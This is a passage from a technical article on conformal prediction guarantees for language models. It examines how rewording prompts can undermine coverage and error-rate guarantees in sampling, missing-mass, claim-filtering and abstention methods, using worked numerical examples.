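The PA score did best on all three datasets, but this measure counts too much coverage the same as too little. LAC covered 97% of the reworded HaluDial questions overall, so most of its 7.9 points come from excess coverage. Chance alone would produce an average difference of about 2.8 points with 150 calibration and 150 test questions per cluster, so the PA score's coverage on HellaSwag and HaluDial was about as even as this test could show.

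The guarantee requires the features and scores to be jointly exchangeable between calibration and testing, but a reworded question might be assigned to a different cluster from its original. Xin and colleagues therefore used a machine-made rewording of every calibration and test question to assign it to a cluster. A developer who can produce such rewordings of the calibration questions could also compute the scores from them, which would restore exchangeability without assuming closedness.

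Clusters based on meaning also do little to help speakers of a dialect. They would need a threshold fitted to labelled questions in their own wording. With 150 such questions, coverage for the group would usually be within about five percentage points of 90%.

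## Does the problem carry over to free-text answers?

Most questions people ask language models come without a list of options, so a conformal method can't score every possible answer and return the ones below a threshold. Researchers have designed other guarantees for free text, but these also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts, and rewording can break that assumption. With free text, unlike multiple choice, the model may also never produce a correct answer under some wordings, and then no threshold can include one.

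### Sampling until the set probably has a good answer

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the prediction set by sampling:

1. The model generates an answer.
2. The program discards it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set or if its quality score is too low. Otherwise the answer joins the set.
3. The program stops if its confidence in the whole set is high enough. If not, it samples again, up to a fixed budget, which was 20 samples in the experiments.

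Calibration sets the three cutoffs, for similarity, quality and confidence. It also requires a rule for which answers count as acceptable, because a free-text question can have many good answers. For trivia questions, an answer had to match a reference answer exactly, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. For news summaries, the output had to overlap enough with a summary written by a person.

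The promise has two levels:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration samples lead to cutoffs that succeed on at least 90% of new prompts. Ordinary coverage guarantees 90% only on average over calibration samples.

To get this extra assurance, the method tests each combination of cutoffs. Suppose one combination fails on 80 of 1,000 calibration prompts. If its true failure rate were 10%, 80 or fewer failures would occur only about 2% of the time, so the combination passes at δ = 0.05. A combination that fails on 90 prompts doesn't pass, because 90 or fewer failures would occur about 16% of the time. A correction for testing many combinations keeps the overall risk at δ.

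In tests on trivia, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. Calibration and test prompts came from the same dataset each time. Quach and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover a shift between calibration and use. They suggest that weighting could extend it to some shifts, but they did not test this.

The prompt's wording affects which answers the model samples and the quality score each one gets. The score is the answer's probability given the prompt, adjusted for length. The confidence in the set can also depend on wording, for example when it equals the highest quality score so far. Suppose the program stops once confidence reaches 0.60. Under the original wording, a wrong first answer scores 0.50, so sampling continues and the third answer is correct. Under a new wording, the same wrong answer scores 0.70, and the program stops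 with only that answer in the set.

The wording of a question can also affect whether the acceptance rule accepts a correct answer. If a rephrased question leads the model to write "It's Canberra" instead of "Canberra", an exact-match rule rejects the answer. The measured failure rate then rises, although the answer is just as useful to the user.

Rewording the calibration prompts as well takes more work for free text than for multiple choice, where the old labels still apply. In free text, the model gives new answers to the reworded prompts, and these need new judgments. An automatic rule is a cheap way to make them, but Quach and colleagues consider judgments by real users the most reliable, and those are expensive.

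### When no sample is correct

The same paper uses a toy model to show the effect of sampling. In this model, each sample independently has probability p of being acceptable, and p is the same for every prompt. All k samples then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.20, 11 samples are enough for a 90% target, because they all fail only 8.6% of the time.

Now suppose that rewording lowers p to 0.05. The chance that all 11 samples fail is then 57%, so coverage drops from 91% to 43%. Reaching 90% would take 45 samples. With a budget of 20, coverage can't exceed 64%, even if the program keeps every sample.

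In multiple choice, recalibrating on reworded questions can always reach the target, since a high enough threshold admits every option. In the toy example, recalibrating can't reach the target, and the method of Quach and colleagues would report that no combination of cutoffs works. A developer who calibrates only on the original prompts doesn't get this warning.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) deals with this limit by adding a label, "everything else", which stands for every answer the model has not sampled. A set with this label always covers the correct answer, but it tells the user almost nothing. Suppose the samples include the correct answer for 70% of prompts. To reach 90% coverage, the label must appear in the sets for at least 20% of prompts. If rewording the prompts lowers the share with a correct sample to 60%, the label must appear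 for at least 30%.

The method decides when to add the label by estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the correct answer is not among the first t samples:

θ(x, t) = P(Y ∉ {y₁, …, y_t} | X = x)

A classical estimate of the missing mass, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the share of samples whose answer has appeared exactly once. If two of 20 samples have answers that appear only once, the estimate is 10%. Noorani and colleagues also use the missing mass to divide a limited number of samples among prompts. Their method keeps sampling for a prompt as long as another sample would substantially reduce that prompt's missing mass.

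The missing-mass estimate works well when the model samples each answer about as often as it is correct. If a rewording makes the model answer "Sydney" 20 times out of 20 when asked for Australia's capital, the estimated missing mass is zero, although the correct answer was never sampled. Calibration allows for such mistakes at the rate they occur on calibration prompts. If they are more common on reworded prompts, the method will leave out "everything else" too often.

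### Removing doubtful claims

A long response usually mixes true and false statements, so another approach is to delete the doubtful ones. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, describe this approach and attribute versions of it to Mohri and Hashimoto and to Cherian and colleagues, both from 2024. The program splits a response into claims, gives each one a confidence score, often by asking another language model, and removes those with low scores. The promise concerns the expected loss:

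E[ℓ(X, F(Y))] ≤ α

Here Y is the model's response, F(Y) is what remains after filtering, and ℓ can be set to 1 if any false claim remains and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10, on average at most 10% of filtered responses contain a false claim.

A simple way to calibrate is to record, for each calibration response, the highest confidence score among its false claims, or zero if it has none. With 19 responses and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 18th smallest of these values, by the same rank argument as in multiple choice. The program keeps only claims that score above it. According to Emmenegger and colleagues, Mohri and Hashimoto count an empty response as factual, so the method can always meet its target by deleting everything, even if the model produces no correct answer. The user may therefore get very little.

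The wording of the input can change both the model's response and the confidence scores of its claims. Suppose a filter removes claims that score below 0.80, including a false claim that scores 0.70. If a paraphrase of the input leads the model to make the same claim more confidently, raising its score to 0.85, the filter keeps it.

Response length also matters. "Who was Marie Curie?" might produce five claims and "Tell me about Marie Curie" might produce 20. If each claim that passes the filter independently has a 1% chance of being false, 4.9% of the short responses contain a false claim, compared with 18.2% of the long ones. A threshold that suits the first wording would then be too low for the second, even if the scores were equally good for both.

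Emmenegger and colleagues object that deleting claims can leave a response incoherent or useless, especially when later claims depend on earlier ones, as in a mathematical solution. Their method keeps or rejects whole responses. It multiplies the confidence scores of the claims and accepts a response if the product is high enough, with the option to abstain. If every claim scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five claims and 0.36 for 20, so a wording that draws out longer responses may lead to more refusals instead of more errors. The proof still assumes exchangeable prompts.

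### Answering only when the samples agree

A system can also decline to answer when its samples disagree. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, draw ten answers to a prompt and use sentence embeddings to group them by meaning. Their uncertainty score is the entropy of the groups' shares, rescaled from 0 to 1. They then raise the score when the groups look unreliable, for instance when the largest has few members.

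The threshold τ comes from the calibration prompts that the model answered correctly. The theorem promises

P(uncertainty ≤ τ | the answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.10, the theorem guarantees that the system accepts at least 90% of the model's correct answers. It doesn't imply that the error rate among accepted answers stays within the user's limit, as Karimi and colleagues claim in their abstract. Suppose the model would answer 600 of 1,000 prompts correctly and the system accepts 540 of those answers. This satisfies the theorem regardless of how many wrong answers the system also accepts. If it accepts 100 wrong answers, 16% of accepted answers are wrong, and if it accepts 300, 36% are.

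The measured error rates did stay below α:

| α | Prompts answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.10 | 75.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.20 | 89.4% | 17.8% |

These results depend on how well the uncertainty score separated right answers from wrong ones on those prompts, and rewording the prompts can change that. If correct answers become more scattered, the system declines too many of them, which violates the guarantee. If wrong answers become more uniform, the system accepts more of them, which the guarantee doesn't rule out.

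Karimi and colleagues illustrate their adjustment with the question about Australia's capital. Nine samples are Sydney and one is Canberra, which gives an uncertainty u of 0.55. This is below the threshold of 0.58, so the system would return the wrong answer, but the adjustment raises u to 0.62 and the system declines to answer. If a rewording makes all ten samples Sydney, the entropy is zero, and so are the odds u/(1 − u). The adjustment multiplies these odds, so it can't raise them above zero, and the system returns Sydney. The entropy filter in *SConU* has a similar weakness.

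Grouping answers by meaning handles differences in the wording of outputs, not inputs. It treats "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" as the same answer, but all ten answers still come from one wording of the prompt. Cox and colleagues found that the spread of such answers depends partly on how the prompt is worded.

Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, also address rewording in the outputs, by paraphrasing the reference answers so that a correct response in different words doesn't count as an error. Their basic guarantee is that a new response will probably fall within the range of typical responses, but a typical response can still be wrong. The guarantee assumes that batches of responses are exchangeable, and rewording the prompts could break that assumption too.

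### Checking single claims

Xin and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a test of rewording, in which Qwen3-8B labeled claims from the FEVER fact-checking benchmark as true or false. The table gives coverage under split conformal prediction with a 90% target.

| Score | No rewording | Test-only rewording | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 93.7% | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| Model's probabilities averaged over paraphrases | 93.7% | 90.7% | 89.4% |
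| PA | 94.0% | 91.2% | 90.5% |

When only the test inputs were reworded, coverage fell by 3.2 points for LAC and by 2.8 points for the PA score, which uses a trained classifier and several paraphrases. Both stayed above 90%, mainly because they started well above it. The average set size was one label throughout the table, so coverage was essentially the accuracy of the top label, as it was for the PA score on HaluSum. A 95% target would have been a better test, because some sets would have had to include both labels.

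The experiment also reworded the claims, not a user's prompt. In a system that checks its own responses, a claim is part of the model's output. The results therefore show how rewording a claim affects a fact-checker, but not whether a user who rephrases a question gets a response with more false claims. Neither this experiment nor the main tests by Quach and colleagues and Karimi and colleagues measured a free-text guarantee after rewording only the later prompts.

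Checking single claims reliably doesn't guarantee that every claim in a response is labeled correctly, just as coverage under each wording of a question doesn't guarantee coverage under all wordings at once. If a checker labels each of ten claims correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it labels all ten correctly in only 35% of responses. To guarantee 90% without assuming independence, it would have to label each claim correctly 99% of the time.

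Also, unlike claims in a benchmark, the claims in a response depend on each other, and a program has to extract them. Extraction can remove a qualification or leave a pronoun unclear. Xin and colleagues call their experiment preliminary and leave both claim extraction and guarantees for whole responses to future work.
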